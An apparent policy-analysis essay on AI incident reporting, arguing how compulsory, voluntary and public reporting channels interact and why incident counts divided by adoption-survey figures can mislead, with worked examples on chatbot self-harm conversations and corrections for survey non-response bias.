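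Short deadlines distort reports in a different way. A company that must file within two or five days often does not know what went wrong, so its first report has little detail. NHTSA expects companies to send updates for 9 per cent of serious Level 2 crashes and 4 per cent of those involving automated driving systems. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to notify the authority quickly and send a fuller account after the investigation. The EU's Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report.

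A company also has to consider that admitting its model was at fault may help a claimant's lawyer. NHTSA's estimate of two hours for each crash report includes 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. Reports written with this risk in mind can be true but explain almost nothing. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because an investigator needs to know what instructions the agent received, which tools it used and how it reasoned. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that voluntary databases usually lack this information because it is sensitive. They recommend specifying what a report must contain, and what logs companies must keep and give investigators on request. Such a rule would affect what companies record about failures as well as what they disclose.

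### What only volunteers will tell

No compulsory scheme is likely to capture most near misses. One hospital study found that 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, and another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. People can learn from near misses without anyone being hurt. But if Level 2 manufacturers had to report 300 near misses for every one of their 3,704 expected crashes, at two hours each, the work would take about 2.2 million hours a year. NHTSA estimates that complying with the whole order takes 19,208 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time people across all the companies. NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports, citing the extra burden.

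A near miss is also easy to conceal, and a person who expects punishment for admitting one will keep quiet. ASRS deals with this by removing names, limiting the FAA's power to use reports for enforcement, and having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the scheme. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The railways copied the model without success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, which NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. With 3 per cent of companies taking part, its reports could provide little information about the rest.

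AI may resemble the railways more than the airlines. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Several of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which the AI industry almost entirely lacks. Airlines also report on one activity, flying, whereas a single AI model may give legal advice, write code and talk to a teenager in distress, and the people who see it fail do not share a profession. These are reasons to expect low participation from companies, but they are weaker objections to a reporting channel for individual employees, who need protection from their employer more than a joint scheme with it.

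### Combining the two

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports of defined incidents, voluntary reports of anything outside that definition, and an easy way for the public to report. Its *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* cites American health care, where relying on voluntary reporting produced data that missed incidents and could not be compared.

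If the hospital triage program ranks a stroke patient last and the patient dies, a compulsory rule should bring a report from the hospital or the developer. If a nurse notices the error in time, it is likely to be reported only through a voluntary channel. If the hospital never connects the death with the software, the patient's family may be the first to ask whether the software contributed. People can also report incidents that companies' own monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

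A government reporting channel would still miss most users' complaints. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a public authority. Wei and Heim therefore want AI companies to run their own systems for user reports. The complaints would stay with the companies unless a separate rule required companies to pass them on to the authorities.

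Wei and Heim support several channels but warn against merging them. Few schemes can both teach everyone about safety, which requires candid reporters, and hold companies to account, which requires names and penalties. They suggest separate systems, perhaps under separate bodies. A regulator can also have a reason not to want reports, if a long list of incidents would reflect badly on its work. An agency without regulatory powers is better insulated from that pressure.

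European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary occurrence reports in one legal framework. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, describes how the EU pairs these reports with the removal of identities and a "just culture" of non-punitive treatment. It proposes a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The aviation rules developed in an industry with licensed pilots and a long habit of reporting, and this approach is untested in software companies.

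The cost of reporting is the weaker of the two main objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company incurs costs only when an incident occurs, and that officials can ask for more documentation as severity rises. The crash order's ten full-time workers are a small cost for an industry with millions of vehicles on the road. But that cost stays low partly because a crash is easy to recognise. A chatbot company asked to report every answer that contributed to "serious harm" would first have to search millions of conversations, which raises privacy problems, and a small firm that only uses the chatbot could not do it at all.

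Liability is harder to settle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering legal protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, to firms that disclose near misses. This has little downside when nobody was harmed, because there is no victim with a claim. Extending the same protection to actual injuries would let a company reduce what it owes by reporting them promptly. One compromise is to bar claimants from using the report in court but still let them sue over the event. They would then have to prove fault from other records, which is possible only if the company had to keep them.

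Adding channels also makes the totals harder to interpret. An official who adds compulsory, voluntary and public reports together may count one failure three times, and a publicity campaign for the voluntary channel will look like a rise in harm. The compulsory reports come closest to a count of incidents, but only for events that companies can readily detect and the law defines clearly. The confidential reports are worth reading individually to learn what went wrong and who caught it.

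## Can incident counts and adoption figures be combined into a measure of risk?

Dividing a count of AI incidents by a figure for AI adoption gives the risk of harm per use only if the incident database includes every harm and the adoption survey measures every use.

### Three factors behind one count

The number of recorded incidents is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure and by the reporting probability. Comparing two periods therefore gives:

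**growth in recorded incidents = growth in exposure × change in harm per exposure × change in reporting probability**

Each term is the later value divided by the earlier one, so 2 means a doubling and 0.5 a halving. The table shows four ways a count can double.

| What happened | Exposure | Harm per use | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
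| More harmful systems | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| More reporting | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Far more use of safer systems | ×4 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 |

The count is the same in all four cases, so an official who wants to know how harm per use has changed needs estimates of both exposure and reporting.

Adoption surveys give a poor estimate of growth in exposure because they count users, not uses. Between December 2025 and November 2026 the BTOS rate rose by a factor of 1.4. Suppose recorded incidents doubled over those months and reporting did not change. Dividing 2 by 1.4 would give a rise of about 40 per cent in incidents per use. But if firms that already had AI used it much more, so that total uses tripled, incidents per use fell by a third.

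### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for one kind of harm. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, American users who sought its support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. There is no public count of such conversations, so they combined several figures.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | Published user counts, with straight lines between them |
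| Share of those users in the US | About 18% | A statistics website |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | About 75%, falling to about 60% | A web-traffic company |
| Weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Share of those conversations with a bad answer | 60% to July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | Estimated from OpenAI's test results |

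For January 2024, the first three inputs give about 34 million American chatbot users a week, of whom 0.15 per cent is about 50,000. Repeating the sum for every month gives 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Multiplying by the share of bad answers gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore rose by about two-thirds, while harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this last division upside down, as 3 over 1.7, but its result is right.)

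Exposure appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that ratio and largely cancels. Harm per conversation in 2024 is the 60 per cent failure rate that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. For 2025 it is an average of 60, 20 and 8 per cent, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. The finding that chatbots became safer per use therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

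OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it chose test conversations likely to draw out bad answers, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The true numbers of harmful conversations are probably well below 2.4 and 4 million. If the tests exaggerate by the same factor in both years, the ratio of 0.56 still holds, but it also depends on which test the analyst picks. Clinicians who reviewed 630 answers to difficult self-harm conversations found 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, the older default, whereas the case study's fall from 60 to 8 per cent is a drop of 87 per cent. With the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been between 0.7 and 0.8 of its 2024 level, depending on how the model used in August and September performed.

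Between the August and October models, the failure rate fell by 61 per cent on one of OpenAI's automated tests and by an estimated 65 per cent in real traffic. On the two self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it fell by 44 and 47 per cent. Together, these results make it fairly credible that ChatGPT improved, but less credible that chatbots in general did. Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026, and many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps such as Character.AI.

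Mengesha and colleagues quantified their uncertainty by giving each harm estimate a factor of 2, meaning a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. They then used a computer to draw many possible values, and classified 58.6 per cent of the draws as "mitigating", 31.6 per cent as "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent as "escalating".

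The 58.6 per cent for "mitigating" is deliberately cautious because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction is in doubt. Under the same assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of the draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The score also depends heavily on the factors, which are the analysts' rough judgements. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, "mitigating" would drop to about 39 per cent and "unclassifiable" would be highest, at about 49 per cent. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other.

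In the AIID, by contrast, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. If reporting had stayed the same, harm would have grown sixfold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation would have doubled. Entries about individual people rose from two to six in the AIID and from one to three in AIM, and on that basis harm per conversation would not have changed. An official could therefore report that harm per conversation had doubled, stayed level or nearly halved.

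Reporting probably rose, because lawsuits over teenagers' deaths brought the subject to reporters' attention. A 3.6-fold increase in reporting would be needed to reconcile the AIID's 12 entries with the estimated harm. But that calculation wrongly treats entries and conversations as the same unit. One entry may describe a death that followed thousands of messages over several months. Three of the 12 entries describe safety tests, and another three describe a general pattern.

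One of those three general entries covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind the 12 entries, it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Most of the increase came from the OpenAI entry and one about chatbot personas. OpenAI's disclosure therefore both supplied the exposure estimate and raised the recorded harm. The 4 million conversations don't show how many people were injured or died, so the estimate doesn't measure severity.

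### How a comparison between sectors can reverse

Suppose two sectors each use AI 10 million times a year. Sector A runs vehicles, whose crashes happen in public, and sector B runs software that screens applicants. Large firms dominate sector B.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 2 | 10 |
| Harms a year | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 0.5% |
| Recorded incidents | 2,000 | 500 |
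| Recorded incidents per 1,000 true uses | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Uses estimated from a survey | 10 million | 15 million |
| Recorded incidents per 1,000 estimated uses | 0.2 | 0.033 |

Even with perfect figures for use, sector A looks four times as dangerous as sector B, although B is five times as dangerous as A. The order reverses because incidents in A are 20 times as likely to be reported.

The survey then makes the error larger. In sector B, 40 per cent of firms use AI, but users are 2.25 times as likely as non-users to answer, so the odds formula gives a published rate of 60 per cent. An official who scales up from that rate will estimate 15 million uses instead of the true 10 million. Dividing B's few recorded incidents by that estimate makes A look six times as dangerous as B. If large firms dominated sector A instead, the survey's error would partly offset the database's, and A would look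 2.7 times as dangerous, so the ranking would still be wrong.

A survey cannot overstate a true adoption rate of 40 per cent by more than a factor of 2.5, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. The ratio between the reporting probabilities of two kinds of incident has no such limit. In the invented example of the six filters, a collision was about 300 times as likely to reach a database as a wrongful refusal.

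Data from English hospitals show that dividing incident reports by a reliable measure of activity does not correct for differences in reporting. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) divided each hospital trust's incident reports by its number of admissions. These reporting rates had almost no correlation with death rates (−0.01) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff felt that the hospital encouraged reporting, and lower where staff expected punishment. Death rates are an imperfect measure of safety, since most patients who die were already very ill. Even so, Howell and colleagues advised against judging hospitals by their reporting rates, which the regulator was already examining.

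Exposure is only one of the things that must match for two systems to be compared fairly. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the recorded event must reflect the danger in question, the systems must operate in similar conditions, and the records must capture events in the same way. For example, a robotaxi that drives only in dry weather on mapped streets may have a low crash rate that would not hold elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also point out that the developer or operator often holds the best exposure data and has an interest in the result, as OpenAI did in the chatbot case.

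### Indices of incidents per use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harm per use for AI as a whole, similar to road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, setting every series to 1 in 2023 and averaging the series within each index.

The incident index combines AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as those on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access, which has double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent.

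Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single series, but this check cannot detect a bias that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that media coverage increasingly misses AI failures as they become routine, which would lower the ratio without any gain in safety. Company figures rise when a company gets better at catching misuse, and they include harms that the company prevented. Newer models may also process many more tokens to answer the same question, which raises measured use without adding opportunities for harm.

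The size of the fall in incidents relative to use also depends on which series are compared. AIID entries divided by business spending fell to 8.7 per cent of their 2023 level. In the only pair from a single provider, OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues have three annual data points, some of them missing for 2023, so they claim only that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

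An insurer also needs to know how severe incidents are. Trout and colleagues contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025, and conclude that the worst losses per incident are growing. If incidents per use fell by 80 per cent while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double.

Other denominators give different results. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates exposure from the GitHub stars of eight open-source tools (programmers use stars to bookmark software projects). Relative to that estimate, and after an adjustment for public attention, deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there. But fraudsters who pay for a finished app add no stars, so the estimate may miss much of the growth in use.

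### Do stable biases cancel?

Defenders of these methods argue that biased data can show trends accurately even when the levels are wrong. Mengesha and colleagues write that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using the same method of measurement. The algebra is correct for a single kind of harm. If a database records 2 per cent of wrongful refusals every year, its count doubles when refusals double.

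The argument fails for totals that mix different harms. In the earlier invented example, there were 10,000 collisions and 10,000 refusals, and the database holds 2,430 of the collisions and eight of the refusals. If refusals double and collisions stay level, the true total rises by 50 per cent, but the database's total rises by only 0.3 per cent, from 2,438 to 2,446, although neither reporting probability has changed.

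Stable biases do not cancel out in adoption surveys either. In the statistical office's invented survey, true adoption grew by a factor of 1.7 but the published rate by only 1.5, even though the ratio of response rates stayed the same. An analyst who measured exposure by the published rate would overstate the change in harm per use.

Reporting may not be stable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the AIID's monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. From 2019 to early 2025 the correlation was 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.2. When the researchers sorted the months of each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance.

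The low correlation is weaker evidence of changing reporting than it appears. The AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months and never more than four in a month, so chance alone would keep the correlation low. The database also included some cases from outside California. But the comparison does show that officials could not have used the database to follow monthly changes in collisions. The AIID's reports on these vehicles also appeared 170 days after the event on average, so its counts for the latest months are always too low.

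Drug safety has clearer examples of changes in reporting. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, possibly because doctors had learned to recognise the problem, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. News coverage of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, also led many more patients to report them, according to *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction*. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* uses the term "notoriety bias" for extra reports of an effect that people already know about.

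A new law can have a larger effect on incident counts. British organisations reported 13,840 personal data breaches to the regulator in the first year of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, up from 3,311 the year before, according to ITPro's *Businesses more reliant on ICO as data breach reports explode*. The regulation made many of these reports compulsory, so the fourfold rise is weak evidence that breaches had become more common. AI incident counts could jump in the same way when the EU's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

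Changes to survey questions and reporting rules distort trends in adoption figures and incident counts. The BTOS rate rose from about 10 to 17 per cent when the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. If incident counts stayed the same, an analyst who treated that rise as growth in exposure would find that harm per use had fallen by about 40 per cent within weeks.

Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to autonomous vehicles, using the federal crash reports. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025 while estimated mileage more than tripled, so reported crashes per mile fell to about 58% of their 2024 level. They gave the crash counts an uncertainty factor of only 1.1, but NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025. If that change kept a tenth of the year's crashes out of the count, the true figure was about 64%, which is still an improvement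 but a smaller one.

The organizations that supply the data can also change. For attacks on financial companies, Mengesha and colleagues used an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, which pools cases from police, insurers and investigators. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mainly to chance and to changes in who contributed cases, and declined to classify the trend. They also declined to classify the trends in wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors and in deepfake investment scams, so they classified only two of their five worked cases.

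An official who cannot measure the reporting probability can still work out how much it would have to change to overturn a conclusion. In the chatbot case, AIID entries grew sixfold and exposure threefold, so a doubling in reporting would explain the apparent rise in harm per conversation. The French warning and the data-protection law each changed reporting by at least that much, so the AIID's count is very weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous. For the incident index of Trout and colleagues, the rate of harm could have stayed constant only if reporting had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level within two years. That is a much larger change, though a smaller one would be enough if the usage index overstates the growth in opportunities for harm.

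## Can selection bias be corrected after the data are collected?

Analysts can correct some of the selection bias in data they already hold, but only by adding facts or assumptions about the firms or incidents they missed. The statistical office's hypothetical survey is a useful test of each correction because the true figure is known. Of its 10,000 firms, 18 per cent use AI, but the office published 29 per cent.

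### Weighting to known totals

The office can weight its answers so that the respondents match the population on characteristics it already knows, such as size and industry. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 firms are small and 1,000 are large, and that 16 per cent of the small firms and 36 per cent of the large ones use AI. If 10 per cent of small firms and 30 per cent of large firms answer, regardless of whether they use AI, the office receives 900 replies from small firms, including 144 users, and 300 from large firms, including 108 users. The unweighted rate is 21 per cent. Using the number of firms of each size on its business list, the office can count each small-firm reply as 10 firms and each large-firm reply as 3.3. The weighted rate is 18 per cent, which is correct.

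Leaving firm size out of the weights can seriously distort a survey's results. The Census Bureau's Small Business Pulse Survey, which preceded the BTOS, went only to businesses whose email addresses the Bureau held. Gutentag and Caldwell (2022), in *Small Business Pulse Survey Phases 1 through 4*, found that firms with four or fewer employees made up 35 per cent of the weighted answers but 64 per cent of the businesses the survey was meant to describe. In the survey's seventh week, 10.2 per cent of businesses reported adding staff. The rate was 3.9 per cent among the smallest firms, 10.0 per cent among those with five to 19 employees and 19.5 per cent among larger ones. Weighting those three rates by each group's true share of businesses gives about 7 per cent, so the published figure was almost 50 per cent too high.

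The BTOS avoids this fault because the Bureau samples from its full register of businesses and sends letters to firms without an email address. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes two adjustments for firms that do not answer, one by state and size and the other by sector and size. If 100 similar firms receive invitations and 10 reply, each reply counts for 10 firms. There are only three size classes, and the top one starts at 20 employees, so the adjustment for size treats a firm with 20 workers and one with 20,000 alike.

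Weighting by firm size cannot correct for AI users answering more often than non-users of the same size. In the office's survey, 15 per cent of users and 8 per cent of non-users answered. If those rates apply in both size classes, small firms send 821 replies, 26 per cent of them from users, and large firms send 105, 51 per cent of them from users. Weighting by size then lowers the estimated share of firms using AI from 29.2 to 28.8 per cent, but the true share is 18 per cent.

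Hough and Shackelford warn in *An Examination of Nonresponse in the Business R&D and Innovation Survey* that such weights "may not accurately account for the nonresponse bias" if the missing firms differ meaningfully from the rest, even though more than 70 per cent of firms answered that survey.

The usual checks, which compare results under different weights, can miss selection bias. Gutentag and Caldwell recalculated the Pulse Survey's results with two other sets of weights, and the national figures for revenue, staff and hours changed by less than one percentage point. They did not look at questions on AI. In the office's survey, adding size weights changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point, although the error is 11 points.

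In *Measures of Nonresponse Bias for the Quarterly Financial Report*, Krueger, Jeong and Khatiwoda look for better measures of nonresponse bias than the response rate. One they consider is the R-indicator, which equals 1 when all known groups are equally likely to answer. Calculated by firm size, the R-indicator for the office's survey would be about 0.99.

### Finding out about the firms that did not answer

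The most direct correction is to draw a random sample of the firms that did not respond and follow up until they answer. In the office's survey, 9,074 firms did not respond, and 16.9 per cent of them use AI. If interviewers phone a random 500 of these firms and all of them answer, they will find about 84 users. Weighting this result and the original replies by the number of firms each represents gives an estimate of 18 per cent, with a margin of error of about three points. Reminders that doubled the response rates of both users and non-users would not correct the estimate.

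In practice some firms will refuse again. If 60 per cent of the users and 40 per cent of the non-users answer the phone, the interviewers will find a rate of 23 per cent among the silent firms they reach, and the combined estimate will be 24 per cent, which removes almost half of the error.

Follow-up also requires repeated contact, which legislators may restrict. A US spending bill for fiscal year 2026 contained a clause barring the Census Bureau from using the money to "inquire more than twice" for a voluntary answer, according to Research Live's *Proposed US census changes could harm response rates, says letter*.

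Comparing early answers with late ones takes almost no extra work. Suppose 500 of the office's 926 replies arrive in the first few days, and 33 per cent of them come from AI users, compared with only 25 per cent of the 426 that follow a reminder. The fall suggests that reluctant firms use AI less, and that the overall figure of 29 per cent is too high. If the office assumes that firms that never answered resemble the late ones, its estimate drops to 25 per cent. This moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves most of the error, because firms that answer after one reminder are still more willing than those that never answer.

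Comparing late replies with punctual ones can also mislead if the firms are late for some other reason. For example, a large company may need its lawyers to approve the form, and large companies use AI more. The Bureau leaves out BTOS replies that arrive after the two-week window closes, but it could compare them with the punctual ones.

Researchers can match a survey sample to a business register to see how non-respondents differ from respondents in size and pay. Gutentag and Caldwell compared the average payroll of respondents and non-respondents in 29,945 groups, each covering one state, sector and week. The difference was significant in only 14 per cent of the groups, partly because most groups contained few respondents. Where it was significant, respondents had the larger average payroll 95 per cent of the time.

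A register can correct an estimate fully only if it records what the survey asks about. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its employment survey against a nearly complete quarterly census of jobs and wages, according to a statement quoted in the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* reports that researchers linked a household survey to tax records and found that, since 2020, people's incomes had been related to whether they answered, which pushed income estimates upwards. The Census Bureau then released corrected weights. The Census Bureau's business register contains payroll, employment and industry, but not AI use, so it cannot support the same correction for the BTOS.

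### What the Census Bureau has published about the BTOS

US federal standards require an agency to analyse non-response bias when it expects fewer than 80 per cent of a survey's sample to respond, according to Khatiwoda and Pennington's *Quarterly Financial Report Nonresponse Bias Analysis*. The Census Bureau's *BTOS One Year Performance Evaluation* (2023) reported a response rate of about 31 per cent among businesses contacted by email and announced that a study of non-response bias would begin that autumn. The Bureau does not appear to have published the results.

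In its 2026 methodology document, the Bureau warns that its standard errors do not measure systematic bias. It says that it does not directly measure errors other than sampling error, and that estimating them precisely would take special experiments or independent data. Gutentag and Caldwell's study is the closest published substitute, but it covers an earlier survey with a different sample.

Participation in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has fallen. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from about 164,500 businesses to the survey's first set of extra questions on AI, in the winter of 2023–24. Two years later, about 117,000 businesses answered the second set, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The sample was about 1.2 million businesses both times.

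The loss of respondents can explain only a little of the growth in reported AI use. Even if all 47,500 missing businesses would have said no, their absence would raise an adoption rate of 5 per cent, roughly the level in the first winter, only to 7 per cent. The reported rate rose to 18 per cent, partly because the Bureau had broadened its question.

### Modelling the decision to answer

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection without contacting the missing cases. The analyst estimates two equations together, one for whether a firm answers the survey and one for whether it uses AI. Unobserved factors, such as an owner's enthusiasm for technology, may affect both. The model estimates how strongly the unobserved influences on answering are related to those on AI use, and adjusts the adoption rate accordingly.

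To do this reliably, the analyst needs something that affects whether a firm answers but is unrelated to whether it uses AI. Phone calls to randomly chosen firms would work. Suppose the office sends its usual email to 10,000 firms, then calls 5,000 of them, chosen at random.

| | Email only | Email and call |
|---|---|---|
| Firms invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Replies from users | 135 | 216 |
| Replies from non-users | 328 | 656 |
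| Share of replies from users | 29% | 25% |

The firms that received a phone call were chosen at random, and a call does not make a firm adopt AI, so the true rate must be about the same in both halves. The gap between 29 and 25 per cent is therefore evidence of selection bias. The calls brought in 409 extra replies, about 20 per cent of them from AI users. If the firms that still did not answer resemble those that the calls persuaded to reply, the estimate for the whole population is 21 per cent, which is much closer to the truth.

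The remaining error comes from assuming that the most reluctant firms resemble the slightly reluctant ones. Heckman's original model instead assumes that the hidden influences follow a bell-shaped distribution, which determines how AI use changes as firms become more reluctant. With about nine in ten firms missing, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which is hard to check using the replies.

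Existing survey data rarely contain a variable that affects whether a firm responds but not whether it uses AI. Firm size affects both. In the BTOS, the Bureau first contacts a firm by email if it has a valid address, and by letter otherwise. The method of contact probably affects response, but a firm that has given the government a working email address may also be quicker to adopt new software. If an analyst uses a variable that affects both anyway, the model will produce a precise estimate that may be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

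### Ranges that need few assumptions

The economist Charles Manski proposed working out which values the data allow before making any assumption about the missing cases. Suppose 10 per cent of firms answer a survey and 18 per cent of those say they use AI. These AI users make up 1.8 per cent of all the firms. If none of the firms that did not answer uses AI, the true rate is 1.8 per cent. If all of them do, it is 1.8 plus 90, or 91.8 per cent. The range is always as wide as the share of firms that did not answer.

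Those figures are close to the BTOS's response and adoption rates, although its 18 per cent is a weighted estimate. The range also holds only if the respondents told the truth. Each further assumption about the firms that did not respond narrows the range.

| Assumption about the silent firms | Possible adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8–91.8% |
| They use AI at most twice as often as respondents | 1.8–34.2% |
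| They use AI between half and twice as often as respondents | 9.9–34.2% |
| They use AI between half as often and as often as respondents | 9.9–18% |

An official can defend or reject each line separately. The last line depends on the assumption that AI users are more eager to answer, which is plausible but unproven. If a rule would be worth having at any adoption rate above 10 per cent, the third line is almost enough to decide whether to adopt it, and the official does not need an exact figure.

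A high response rate narrows the range of possible values without any assumptions about non-respondents. In Norway's innovation experiment, 95 per cent of firms answered the compulsory version of the survey and 32 per cent of those were innovators, so the true share was between about 30 and 35 per cent. For the voluntary version, which 41 per cent answered, the range was 17 to 76 per cent.

The published response rate can make the range look narrower than it is. The *AI Survey Appendix* gives two response rates for the 602 answers to a late-2025 survey of American chief financial officers. They are 24 per cent of the full panel of about 2,500, and 45 per cent of the roughly 1,330 who had answered at least once in 2024 or 2025. The second rate excludes people who may have moved on, but also people who lost interest, so the true range is between 55 and 76 points wide.

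The same reasoning applies to incident databases. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) ask whether a failure is more likely to cause harm when a system acts with less human oversight. They propose using Manski's ranges to account for unreported incidents but do not apply them to any database.

Unrecorded failures can change which kind of AI system appears more likely to cause harm when it fails. Suppose a database holds 100 failures of highly automated systems, 40 of them harmful, and 100 failures of closely supervised systems, 20 of them harmful. If a tenth of all failures of each kind went unrecorded, the true harmful share is between 36 and 46 per cent for the automated systems and between 18 and 28 per cent for the supervised ones, depending on how many of the missing ones were harmful. The automated systems still have the higher share.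 If half went unrecorded, the ranges are 20 to 70 per cent and 10 to 60 per cent, and either kind could have the higher share. We can be sure that the automated systems do only if fewer than one in six failures of each kind is missing. Across studies of drug safety reporting, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 per cent.

Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR, the formula is:

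**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

In the example, RR is 2, because 40 per cent is twice 20 per cent, and the E-value is 3.4. A hidden factor, such as careless management, would have to make both high automation and harm at least 3.4 times as likely to account for the whole difference.

The E-value can make a result look more robust to uneven reporting than it is, because uneven reporting distorts the data differently from a hidden cause. Suppose harmful failures of highly automated systems are 2.7 times as likely as harmless ones to reach the database, while for supervised systems the two are equally likely. The odds formula then gives a true harmful share of 20 per cent for both kinds of system, and the difference disappears.

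### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many of a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their lists. With two lists of incidents:

**estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both**

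Suppose list A has 200 chatbot injuries, list B has 150, and 75 appear on both. List B therefore includes 37.5 per cent of the cases on list A. If it includes the same share of all cases, the total is 150 / 0.375, or 400. The two lists include 275 different cases, so 125 would be missing from both.

The calculation is correct only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and AIM do not meet this condition because both depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that the two databases' sources probably overlap substantially. Suppose there were 1,000 injuries and journalists covered 400 of them. If list A included half of the covered cases and list B, independently, included 37.5 per cent, the lists would again have 200 and 150 cases with 75 in common. The estimate would still be 400, which leaves out the 600 injuries that did not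 reach the news.

Even among the covered cases, the independence rule is likely to fail, because a death that every newspaper reports will probably reach both databases, while a story in one local paper may reach neither. If that raised the overlap from 75 to 120, the estimate would fall to 250, below the 400 injuries that journalists covered.

Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. AIM sometimes splits one incident into several entries. If each of list B's 150 cases appeared twice and the analyst counted the copies as new cases, the estimate would double to 800.

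Small numbers make the estimate even less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm for 2025 in the AIID and three in AIM. The formula would give a total of 18 if the databases had one case in common, nine if they had two, and six if they had all three, which would imply that the AIID had missed no cases.

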